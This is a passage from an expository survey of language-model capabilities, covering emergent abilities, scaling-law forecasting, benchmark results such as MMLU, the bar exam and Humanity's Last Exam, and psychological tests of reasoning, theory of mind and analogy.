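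The figure of 2.2 applies only to these models, because a different training text, or a different way of splitting it into tokens, would change the loss. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and colleagues (2025) that shows how much the text matters. Elhady and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 2 7B further, one on Basque text alone and the other on Basque with 20% English mixed in. In the end, both versions predicted Basque text almost equally well. Yet the version trained with English gained eight points on multiple-choice tests between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other made no similar gain. Berti and colleagues regard this as contradicting Du and colleagues, but Du and colleagues claimed only that equal loss gives equal ability when the training text is the same.

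It is also unclear what the models acquired at the threshold. To do well on MMLU, a model needs both the relevant knowledge and the ability to match an option with its letter, and some researchers attribute the jump mainly to the matching. But the format can't be the full explanation, because scores on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions in nearly the same format, rose from the beginning. Du and colleagues suspect that MMLU is simply harder.

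### Why a model might suddenly start to memorise

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, produced sharp jumps under controlled conditions and explained them. They wrote short biographies of hundreds of thousands of invented people, giving each a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They mixed the biographies into ordinary web text and trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on the mixture. To test a model, they gave it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether it filled in the exact fact.

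Small models completed almost none of the facts, but above a certain size, accuracy quickly rose to more than 60%. The proportion of biographies in the training text had a similar effect. The 410-million-parameter model completed almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% of the text, and 80% of them when biographies made up 40%. More training did not help below the threshold. A 70-million-parameter model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still scored close to zero.

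Exact match is a strict metric, so Gu and colleagues also measured the loss on the biographies, and found the same abrupt change. They explain that a small model has limited capacity, and can lower its average loss more by learning general patterns of web text than by storing somebody's birthplace. Each additional pattern lowers the loss less than the one before, so at some model size, storing a birthplace lowers it more than learning another pattern. All the invented people appear equally often, so storing any of their facts lowers the loss by about the same amount, and the model starts storing nearly all of them at once.

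This explanation also gives a formula for the threshold. Suppose a model of capacity M has a loss on web text of A·M^−α + C. One more unit of capacity then reduces that loss by an amount proportional to M^−(α+1). Storing a fact reduces the loss in proportion to how often the fact occurs, so the minimum frequency at which storing it is the better use of capacity is also proportional to M^−(α+1). With the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found for model size, a model twice as large could learn facts that occur a little under half as often. Gu and colleagues confirmed the power law on their biographies and on facts from Wikipedia.

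This kind of jump involves no reasoning, since the model is only recalling facts. But Gu and colleagues got similar transitions when they trained models to calculate the slope of a line through two points, so the effect isn't limited to recall. Facts in ordinary text differ in how often they occur, so a model should learn them at different sizes as it grows. Its score on a test that covers many of them should therefore rise more gradually than the score on the invented biographies.

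Large collections of real models show gradual curves. Berti and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Sun and Wang, who analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks from a public leaderboard and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the 12 benchmarks had a sharp transition. Scores followed U-shaped or wavy curves, and gains became unpredictable above about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and about 84 billion on the harder ones. Sun and Wang call this gradual emergence. However, the models came from many developers, who trained them on different data. The results do not rule out jumps within a model family, because the combined trend would still look gradual if each family jumped at a different size.

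### Two models of the same size can turn out differently

Most scaling curves plot one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds at each size and varied only the seed, the number that determines a model's random starting parameters and the random order of its training examples.

For one task, addition, they trained small transformers on numbers of up to 35 digits, written in reverse order with markers to help the model line up the digits, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used 200 seeds for each model size, and 250 for a second task, counting.

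At many sizes, the addition models fell into two groups, one with low accuracy on the longer sums and one with high accuracy. As the models got larger, the proportion in the high-accuracy group rose gradually, as did the average accuracy within that group. But the most common result switched abruptly from low accuracy to high. Someone who trains only one model at each size is likely to get the most common result, and so to see a jump.

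Suppose that successful training runs score 90% and failed ones zero, and that the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average of many runs would climb evenly, from 9% to 27%, 45%, 63% and 81%. A researcher with one model per size might get 0, 0, 90, 90 and 90, and report a threshold at the third size. Another might get 0, 90, 0, 90 and 90, and conclude that the third model had lost the ability. Zhao and colleagues saw such variation on the counting task, where some seeds gave an almost straight line and others a sudden jump.

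They also checked whether exact-match scoring had created the two groups. They used a continuous measure instead, the highest loss on any single token of the correct answer, because one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. The results still formed two groups.

One change was sudden even across hundreds of random seeds. No model could do sums longer than those in its training data until it had at least three layers, or at least two attention units per layer when Zhao and colleagues varied width instead. Single-layer models failed on the longer sums at every width, although they did perfectly on sums of the lengths they were trained on. Most runs still failed at the minimum size, so the size at which a typical run succeeds can be well above the smallest size at which any run does.

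Training a large language model 80 times would be far too expensive, so for MMLU Zhao and colleagues started from an existing small one, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. They reset the weights in its last attention layer and its output layer to random numbers, then trained the model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture, and repeated the experiment with the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

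When MMLU questions made up 5% of the text, almost all the smaller models scored close to zero. At 10% they split into two groups, one still close to zero and the other at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 scored at around chance or better. The larger model did so at only 10%. The smaller models' results at 10% also formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy, and this split was very unlikely to be random (p < 0.001).

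Guessing would score 25%, but these models scored zero because they did not produce a valid option at all. The main difference between the groups was therefore whether a model had relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions. Some models in the better group also recovered part of the original's knowledge, but many did no better than guessing. The experiment is good evidence that training can have two distinct outcomes, but it shows little about knowledge or reasoning.

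A third experiment, on grammar, showed more clearly what the successful models had learned. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted both the correct rule, which depends on sentence structure, and a cruder one based on word order. Test sentences then separated the two. Models with three layers mostly scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. Models with six layers were more consistent. Most of the 80 scored 100%, but some scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule.

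These results count against both sides. A smooth metric does not always smooth out a jump, because individual models can differ in whether they have learned something. But the size at which one model succeeded may depend partly on luck, and it is a poor estimate of the size the task requires. Most of the evidence comes from very small models, and nobody has run the same experiment with hundreds of full-size models.

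### Which disagreements are about words

Wei and Schaeffer's group disagree about how to define GPT-3's ability to add, not about its results. Exact-match scores on long answers rose steeply, while the number of wrong digits fell more evenly. The ability appeared late and quickly if it means getting the total right, but it had been growing all along if it means getting more of the digits right. More data would not settle this, and the better definition depends on the use. An accountant needs the correct total, while someone who wants advance warning of what the next model can do is better off tracking the number of wrong digits.

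"Sudden" also has several meanings. Du and colleagues' curve for MMLU stays flat and then climbs gradually, without a jump. Gu and colleagues' transitions are steep, but a formula predicts where they occur, so they would not count as emergent under Schaeffer and colleagues' definition, which requires a change to be both sharp and unpredictable.

Whether a model improves below its threshold is a question of fact, and the answer varies by task. GPT-3 improved at arithmetic before reaching its threshold, but Du and colleagues' models did not improve on MMLU before reaching theirs. It is also a question of fact whether models of the same size fall into separate groups, and how far in advance anyone can predict a threshold.

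### How well can researchers forecast an ability?

Forecasting performance on a task is hard while every existing model still scores at chance, and much easier once some models have passed the threshold. According to Wei, OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss on some tests from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, while other abilities were unpredictable even from models trained with half the compute.

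Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get some information in that case. If they fine-tuned a model on examples of the task, it rose above chance at a higher loss, and so earlier in its development, than a model that only had a prompt. The more examples they used, the earlier this happened. They described the threshold with the formula

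E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of training examples, E is the loss at which scores start to rise, and k, α and C are constants fitted to the results. They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, to estimate when an ordinary model would acquire the ability without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of openly available models. They fitted the formula using only versions of the 3-billion-parameter model saved at different points in its training, and compared the forecasts with what the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models actually did. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true threshold. They then left out the more advanced versions to see how early a forecast could succeed:

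| Benchmark | How far ahead the forecast worked, in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

These forecasts are useful, but their range is short. The largest PaLM model used nearly nine times as much compute as the next largest, so even the best forecast would not have reached from the smaller model to the larger one. The figure for GSM8K is also slightly optimistic, because a later forecast made with more information narrowly failed.

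Snell and colleagues also estimated that a Llama 2 model would start to succeed on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has been able to check this forecast, because the largest Llama 2 model Meta released has 70 billion parameters. That model solved only 0.16% of the problems. The researchers do not know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It might speed up a change that further training would have brought about anyway, or it might bring out an ability the model already had.

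Other researchers try to measure the rare successes that ordinary tests miss. Berti and colleagues describe PassUntil, a method in which Hu and colleagues (2023) let a model attempt each problem repeatedly and estimate its chance of success from the results. This can detect an improvement from one success in 10,000 attempts to one in 1,000, which exact-match scoring on an ordinary test would record as zero both times. Hu and colleagues tested it only on models with up to 2.4 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) showed that multiple-choice results are harder to forecast because they depend on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one.

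Emergence is only one way a scaling forecast can fail. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18. On the rest, scores jumped, fell, went up and down, varied erratically or showed no trend. Details of the setup mattered a great deal, so a trend found in one study may not hold in another. CommonsenseQA scores, for example, followed a clean trend in one study but went up and down in another, which used fewer answer options and differed in other ways.

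It may be easier to forecast the best score that models can reach. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimated these ceilings from models on a public leaderboard that has since closed, then checked them against models released later. The ceilings held on nearly every task. The exception was a set of the hardest competition mathematics problems, where several newer models exceeded the estimate. A ceiling is also less informative than a threshold, because a developer's next model may fall well short of it.

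The newest work has improved forecasts of loss more than forecasts of ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that poor tuning of settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters, had led many researchers to conclude that scaling laws break down in very small models. When the team tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 256 combinations, they could use models of 4 to 34 million parameters to make an accurate prediction for one with 268 million. Trying this many combinations is feasible because a single run at a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million.

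The predictions became unreliable further from the data. When Lourie and colleagues repeated the estimate with independent sets of runs, the curves agreed closely near the data and then spread apart, mainly because small models give little information about where the loss will eventually level off. They also did not try to predict which tasks a larger model would be able to do. They recommend using small models to choose between designs, assuming that a design that reaches a given loss with less compute will also reach the corresponding abilities with less compute, whatever those turn out to be. That assumption holds only while the training data stays the same, and developers often change the data between models.

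## Which knowledge and cognitive tests do language models pass?

Within about five years, language models went from scoring no better than chance on broad knowledge tests to scoring above the estimated level of human experts. Test writers responded with harder exams, and the best models now answer most of those questions correctly too. Models also pass many psychological tests in their original form, but have sometimes failed when the questions were changed slightly.

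### MMLU, from guessing to saturation

When Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU in 2020, models had recently matched people on two benchmarks of general language understanding, each within about a year of its release. They designed MMLU to be harder by covering subjects that people have to study. In one law question, a salesman ignores a "No salesmen" sign, drives towards a hermit's house and sets off an explosive charge under the driveway. The model has to choose the correct option on whether the salesman can recover damages.

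People recruited online, with no special training, averaged 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would average about 90%. They based this on the scores of the top 5% of candidates in the original exams, and made an educated guess where they had no data. The later figures in this table come from the developers' own reports:

| Year | Model | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 26% |
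| 2020 | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 44% |
| 2021 | Gopher | 60% |
| 2022 | Chinchilla | 68% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 86% |

By January 2026, leading models exceeded 90%, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

GPT-3 scored 69% on US foreign policy but 26% on college chemistry, and nine of its ten worst subjects relied on mathematics or calculation. It could spell out PEMDAS, the American mnemonic for the order of operations, but answered that (1 + 1) × 2 was 3. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that it learned facts more easily than procedures.

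Fine-tuning on question answering also mattered. UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on other question-and-answer sets, scored 49%, five percentage points more than a GPT-3 model 16 times its size.

Scores near the top of the scale are hard to interpret, partly because the answer key contains mistakes. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) checked a sample from every subject and estimated that 6.5% of the questions had errors. More than half of the sampled virology questions had errors. A model can score 100% only by reproducing the key's mistakes, so a difference between 91% and 93% may have little to do with knowledge. Developers also used different prompts when testing their models. *Position* (2026) notes that Stanford's HELM project introduced a standard version of the test for this reason, and that its public leaderboard covers 79 models.

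### The bar exam and other professional exams

OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 with results from many exams written for people. The most famous was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. Half the marks come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from essays. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, which OpenAI described as around the top 10% of test takers. GPT-3.5 had scored in around the bottom 10%.

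GPT-4's results on other exams were more mixed. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) reports that GPT-4 scored 40 percentile points higher than GPT-3.5 on the law school admission test but no higher on the writing section of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants. On the Advanced Placement exam in English literature, it scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori et al., 2023) reports that GPT-4 beat the pass mark on US medical licensing questions by more than 20 points.

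Martínez questioned the bar exam percentile because the organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles. The 90th percentile figure seemed to come from a chart for the February exam in Illinois. Most February candidates have already failed the exam in July, and they score much lower than July candidates. In Illinois, the median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

To compare GPT-4 with first-time candidates, Martínez estimated the mean and spread of their scores from official data, assumed a normal distribution, and calculated what share fell below GPT-4's score. For qualified lawyers, the calculation left out everyone below the pass mark. These are the resulting percentiles, with the July figures from Illinois:

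| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

According to Martínez's abstract, GPT-4 scored at the 48th percentile on the whole exam when compared with those who passed. Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but doubted its essay score because of how the essays were graded. The researchers who ran the original test rejected the lower percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

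Even on Martínez's figures, GPT-4 passed comfortably, with a score close to that of a typical newly qualified lawyer. There is more doubt about what passing means, because the exam covers general principles rather than the law of any particular state, and its multiple-choice questions are unlike lawyers' daily work. People also take the exam without books, whereas GPT-4 had absorbed a great deal of legal text in training, so Martínez thought it was effectively taking an open-book exam.

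### Humanity's Last Exam

As models approached the maximum scores on older tests, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 harder questions from about a thousand subject experts for *Humanity's Last Exam*. One question asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and another asks for a translation of a Roman-era tombstone inscription in Palmyrene script. Most of the questions require a short written answer, so guesses are rarely correct.

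Contributors had to try each question on several leading models, and only questions the models failed went on to human review. This selection made low scores certain at first. The best result on the full set in early 2025 was 8.0%, from OpenAI's o1, and it reflects the selection of questions as well as their difficulty.

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, which o1 did not have, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% when it could search the web and run code, according to the web page *Humanity’s Last Exam*. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam, had another model check the transcripts for signs that Mythos Preview had looked up an answer, and marked confirmed cases wrong. Tools therefore account for some of the rise since early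 2025, but probably only a small part.

Safeguards can also affect scores by making a model refuse questions, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model knew the answer. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions and still scored 53%, the highest score at the time.

The exam had errors of its own. FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, estimated in 2025 that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the answers in chemistry and biology. The exam's makers have since produced HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half of them classed as knowledge and half as reasoning. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) published these scores in October:

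| Model | Reasoning questions | Knowledge questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78% | 50% | 64% |

GPT-3 had been weakest at calculation, whereas these models do worst on obscure facts. The two halves may not be equally hard, so the gap does not prove that the models reason better than they remember, but it makes it difficult to attribute the whole score to recall. Researchers also have little time to study any one exam before the best models saturate it. By early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had already dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, for this reason.

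Phan and colleagues wrote that a high score would show expert performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself show that a model could do research. Research-level mathematics is a better test of that ability, and machine-checked proofs now provide such a test.

### Diagnosis by asking questions

Medical exam questions usually include every finding the candidate needs, but a doctor with a new patient has to decide what to ask and which tests are worth ordering. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this skill that Microsoft built from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case becomes a simulated consultation. The doctor or AI system starts with a few lines about the patient and has to request any further findings from a separate language model, which has access to the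 case file. Every consultation and test adds to a running bill, and the final diagnosis has to match the published one.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO has a language model play a panel of doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, another chooses tests to distinguish between them, and a third looks for evidence against the most likely one. The others monitor the cost and check the panel's work.

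*Building Medical Superintelligence* summarises a larger comparison that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. On the very hard journal cases, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time and generalist physicians 36%, although the physicians could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

Recall alone would not be enough, because the system has to work out what information it is missing. The emergency cases matter most for judging the result, because journals publish cases that are unusual, and a generalist would normally refer such a patient to a specialist. The consultations were also simulated. In the 2025 version, if someone ordered a test that the original doctors had never run, the model with the case file invented a plausible result. Nobody had to examine a patient or notice that a patient was leaving something out. The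 scores are also for the whole system, and a single model answering in the ordinary way might do worse.

### Belief effects in syllogisms

Whether a conclusion follows from its premises has nothing to do with whether it is believable, but people tend to mix the two up. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave students short arguments and recorded how often they accepted each kind:

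| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

"All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" is an invalid argument with a believable conclusion. The students accepted arguments like this more often than valid ones whose conclusions they disbelieved.

Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning*, looked for the same pattern in DeepMind's models, including Chinchilla. They wrote new arguments because the classic ones were probably in the training data, and in some they used invented words, about which nobody has beliefs. The models did better than chance but, like people, tended to call an invalid argument valid when its conclusion was believable.

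The same thing happened on the Wason selection task, in which people see four cards and say which ones they must turn over to check a rule. The models did better with realistic rules, such as "skydivers must have parachutes", than with arbitrary ones. The probabilities they gave to answers also correlated with how long people took to respond.

A program that applied rules of inference to the form of an argument would show none of these effects, so the results count against the idea that the models had learned purely formal logic. They are weaker evidence that the models were not reasoning at all, because people who make these mistakes can still reason. The models may make mistakes similar to people's because of their training text. Most arguments that people write down have conclusions they believe, so believable conclusions and acceptable arguments usually appear together in that text.

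In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) found the bias in newer open models too. They located the layers most involved in judging validity and plausibility, and adjusted those layers' activity as the model ran. The best method raised some models' accuracy by up to 15 points, so those models evidently contained information about validity that they were not fully using.

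### False beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and other mental states to people. Psychologists often test it with a false-belief task, which Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983. A child hears about someone who puts an object in one place and leaves. Somebody else moves the object, and the child has to say where the first person will look for it. Most children pass by about age five. Those who fail point to where the object really is.

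In another version, a container has a misleading label. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such item and a change that the psychologist Tomer Ullman made to it. In outline, the two items are:

| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| The bag | Holds popcorn and has a label saying "chocolate" | Holds popcorn and has a label saying "chocolate", but is transparent |
| What Sam can see | Only the label | The label and the popcorn |
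| What Sam believes is inside | Chocolate | Popcorn |
| GPT-3.5's answer | Chocolate | Chocolate |

The original item comes from work by the psychologist Michal Kosinski, who reported in early 2023 that GPT-3.5 solved about 90% of 40 false-belief tasks and GPT-4 about 95%. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis had written the tasks from scratch, so the models could not have memorised them word for word.

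Ullman (2023) replied in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* that GPT-3.5 also failed when Sam could not read, or when Sam had filled and labeled the bag. Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a high average. If someone claims that a machine can multiply, but it gets the right answer only when the numbers look familiar, its successes do not make up for its failures.

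Kosinski made the scoring much stricter in the published version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), where each task has eight scenarios. One involves a false belief, and three are close variations in which the belief is true, for example because somebody has told the character what is in the bag. The other four are the same scenarios with the contents and label swapped. A model must get all eight right to solve the task, which has a 1 in 256 chance of happening by coin toss. GPT-3.5's score fell to 20%. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about the same as six-year-old children.

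Ullman was therefore right about GPT-3.5, and most of its original score had come from a pattern that ignored what the character could see. The same objection does not invalidate GPT-4's score, because Kosinski's control scenarios test for that mistake.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) used a wider set of tests and compared the models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and did better than them on irony, but it was poor at recognising a faux pas. In the faux pas stories, someone says something hurtful without knowing a crucial fact, for example by calling curtains ugly without knowing they are new. When asked whether the speaker knew, GPT-4 tended to reply that the story did not make this clear. When asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or did not know, it answered correctly, so it had made the inference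 but had not committed to an answer.

Meta's Llama 2, by contrast, appeared to beat people on the faux pas test, but only because it answered that the speaker didn't know in nearly every story, including those where the speaker clearly did.

More recent studies point to improvement, though not in every model. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found that reasoning models perform better on altered items. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 openly available models, many of them small. Only about a third responded to what the character knew, and larger models were more sensitive to it.

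These scores don't show how a model solves the tasks. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) investigated this in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, working mainly in Qwen2.5-14B and interfering with its internal activity. They found a group of attention units in its middle layers that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. These units respond to false beliefs and to outdated photographs, such as one showing a cup on a table after the cup has been moved to a shelf. A similar pattern appeared in problems about aliasing, in which two variable names refer to the same stored data, although these problems involve no people and no natural language.

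The photograph version is a useful control for children. Leslie and Thaiss (1992) found that autistic children who failed false-belief tasks usually passed it, which suggests that people handle the two at least partly differently. Qwen seems to use many of the same mechanisms for both, though Sahin and colleagues leave open whether it also has some that are specific to beliefs. At present, a good score on false-belief tasks is decent evidence that a model can keep an outdated account separate from the facts, but weaker evidence that it has any special grasp of minds.

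### Analogies

GPT-3 matched or outperformed university students on most of the analogy tests in *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2023). In one kind of puzzle, *abcd* changes to *abce*, and the task is to change *ijkl* in the same way. Most people answer *ijkm*, moving the last letter one step along the alphabet. The other tests used verbal analogies, short stories with matching plots, and grids of digits modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which the last cell of a pattern is missing. The digit grids were new, so their answers could not have been in GPT-3's training data.

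Lewis and Mitchell (2024) doubted that the ability was general. In *Using counterfactual tasks to evaluate the generality of analogical reasoning in large language models*, they kept the letter puzzles but shuffled the alphabet, printing the new order above each question. For example, if the alphabet begins *x, l, k, w, b, f* and *xlkw* changes to *xlkb*, then *lkwb* should change to *lkwf*. The rule is still to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. People still did well, but GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse than with the normal alphabet. The models could usually name the next letter in the shuffled alphabet when asked, so the drop was not simply a failure to follow the new order.

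Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that the shuffled version adds a second task, keeping track of positions in an unfamiliar list, and that language models were known to be bad at counting. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to count, it solved the altered puzzles about as well as people.

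This reply explains some of the failures but does not cover all of the evidence. In a follow-up, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell moved the empty cell in the digit grids away from the bottom right corner. The models' scores dropped sharply, even though this change requires no extra counting. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference. On the story analogies, changing the order of the answer options affected the models but not the people. On harder letter puzzles, people also did badly, and the gap between them and the models shrank.

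By 2025, reasoning models could match people's accuracy on some abstract puzzles, so Mitchell's group began to examine the rules behind the answers. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, Beger and colleagues (2025) asked models to solve puzzles from ConceptARC, which uses coloured grids to test simple ideas such as "inside" and "on top of", and to state the rule behind each solution. When the grids came as text, the best models were about as accurate as people, but their rules more often relied on surface features, such as the numbers that stood for the colours. Accuracy therefore overstated their grasp of the ideas. When the grids came as images, accuracy fell steeply and understated the models' grasp, because many of their rules were still the intended ones but the models had failed to apply them.

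### Does a human test measure the same thing in a model?

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the concept for things they cannot observe directly, such as personality. For language models, the problem is usually whether a test that works for people still works. Human exams rely on facts about the people who take them. Someone who passes the bar exam has almost always been to law school, can read a contract and cannot have memorised a whole law library. Examiners therefore do not need to check these things, but a model may pass without the same background abilities.

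Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About a fifth of the benchmarks were meant to measure reasoning. Of the papers, 53.4% gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it claimed to. Of the papers that defined the ability they tested, 47.8% used a contested definition. Only 16.0% of papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released outside conferences, so current practice may be better or worse.

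Bean and colleagues give the AIME mathematics competition as an example of a human exam that can mislead when used to test language models. Candidates may not use calculators, so the exam's writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score would therefore not predict how well it handles larger numbers. Human exams also do not normally ask the same question in several wordings, because a person who understood one version would understand the others. Language models can be sensitive to wording, so Bean and colleagues recommend testing them with several wordings of a question.

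They also recommend testing the component skills separately. GSM8K, for instance, requires reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as logical reasoning, and weakness in any of these could cause a wrong answer. They consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics problems, but urge more caution in using it to draw conclusions about logical reasoning as a whole.

Another approach is to identify underlying abilities from many models' scores. If the same models tend to do well on several tests, a statistician can infer a common factor, as psychologists do with intelligence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations (2026)* points out that larger models do better at almost everything, so this factor may be little more than a measure of size. The paper proposes separating the effect of size from the abilities before interpreting either.

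## Why does a passed test look like sound reasoning, and does it show it?

By 2022, researchers disagreed about whether language models could reason. One group called them "decent zero-shot reasoners", meaning they could reason without solved examples in the prompt. Another concluded that their performance was far from acceptable on planning tasks that people manage easily. Huang and Chang quoted both groups in their survey and set out the evidence on each side.

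### The evidence for and against in 2022

Huang and Chang listed three signs that models reason. The models scored highly on tasks that seem to require reasoning, and they wrote out their steps when prompted with a chain of thought. They also made some human-like errors, such as accepting invalid arguments because the conclusions were believable.

Huang and Chang were not convinced by any of this. They pointed out that a program made of simple rules could score very well on many of the benchmarks, though people would not usually say it can reason. For example, a program for word problems might add the numbers whenever it finds the word "altogether" and subtract them whenever it finds "left". A model's written steps could also be wrong or contradict each other, so it might only be producing text that resembles reasoning. Wei and colleagues had expressed a similar reservation when they introduced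 chain-of-thought prompting. As for the human-like errors, Huang and Chang replied that a model can share some human patterns without behaving like a person in general. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether the model reasons, since a system might reason quite differently from a person.

They then gave four reasons to doubt that models reason:

1. Models failed at complex tasks. GPT-3 and BLOOM, another large model, struggled even with simple everyday planning.
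2. Models made mistakes in their written steps. GPT-3 models could write valid individual steps, but sometimes chose ones that did not lead to a proof.
3. Scores depended on how often certain terms, such as particular numbers, occurred in the training data. Someone who knows how to multiply should manage 23 about as well as 24, however often each appears in print.
4. Models had trouble linking facts they had memorised. A model might have stored a name and an address, for instance, without being able to give the address when asked about the name.

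Huang and Chang thought it too early to say whether models can reason at all, but concluded that "the current models are not yet capable of robust reasoning".

The first point no longer holds as a general claim. The best models now answer most of HLE-Diamond's reasoning questions correctly, and models have produced machine-checked proofs in research mathematics. Models still make mistakes, so the second point is still true, but it was never strong evidence, because people who can reason make mistakes too.

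Huang and Chang noted that the third and fourth points had not yet been carefully examined in models with more than 100 billion parameters, so the points were tentative even for GPT-3. High scores cannot refute them, because a model could pass a mathematics exam and still do better with common numbers than with rare ones. Only a test that varies the numbers would show this.

### From passing an exam to being able to reason

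The everyday inference from a test result has two premises:

1. People who pass this exam can reason about its subject.
2. The model passed this exam.
3. Therefore, the model can reason about the subject.

This deduction is invalid because its first premise is only about people. Changing that premise to "anything that passes this exam can reason about its subject" makes the argument valid, but watching people take exams has not established this broader premise.

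Most people who infer reasoning ability from a pass probably mean only that the pass makes the ability likely. How likely depends on how often candidates who can't reason pass anyway. Suppose that half the candidates can reason about the subject, and 90% of those pass. If only 5% of the others pass, a candidate who passes has a 95% chance of being able to reason (0.90 divided by 0.90 + 0.05). If 60% of the others pass, the chance is only 60%, up from 50% before the exam.

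People rarely pass a test without reasoning, because learning the principles is easier than memorising an answer to every possible question. People are also fairly good at judging each other's abilities from test results. Mercier (2026) found that participants could accurately predict how well another person would do at arithmetic, and that their predictions were consistent with a rational statistical model.

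Language models can train on far more text than a person could read. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024). A person who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 2.6 billion words in 60 years. If a token is three quarters of a word, Llama 2's training text was more than 500 times as long. A student might work through a few hundred practice questions, while a model's training text can include many past exam papers and discussions of the answers.

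Neural networks can also memorise millions of examples. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which networks learned labels that researchers had assigned at random, so there was no rule to discover. They compare a model that has seen the test questions to a student who finds the answer key online. The student's perfect score would be poor evidence of understanding.

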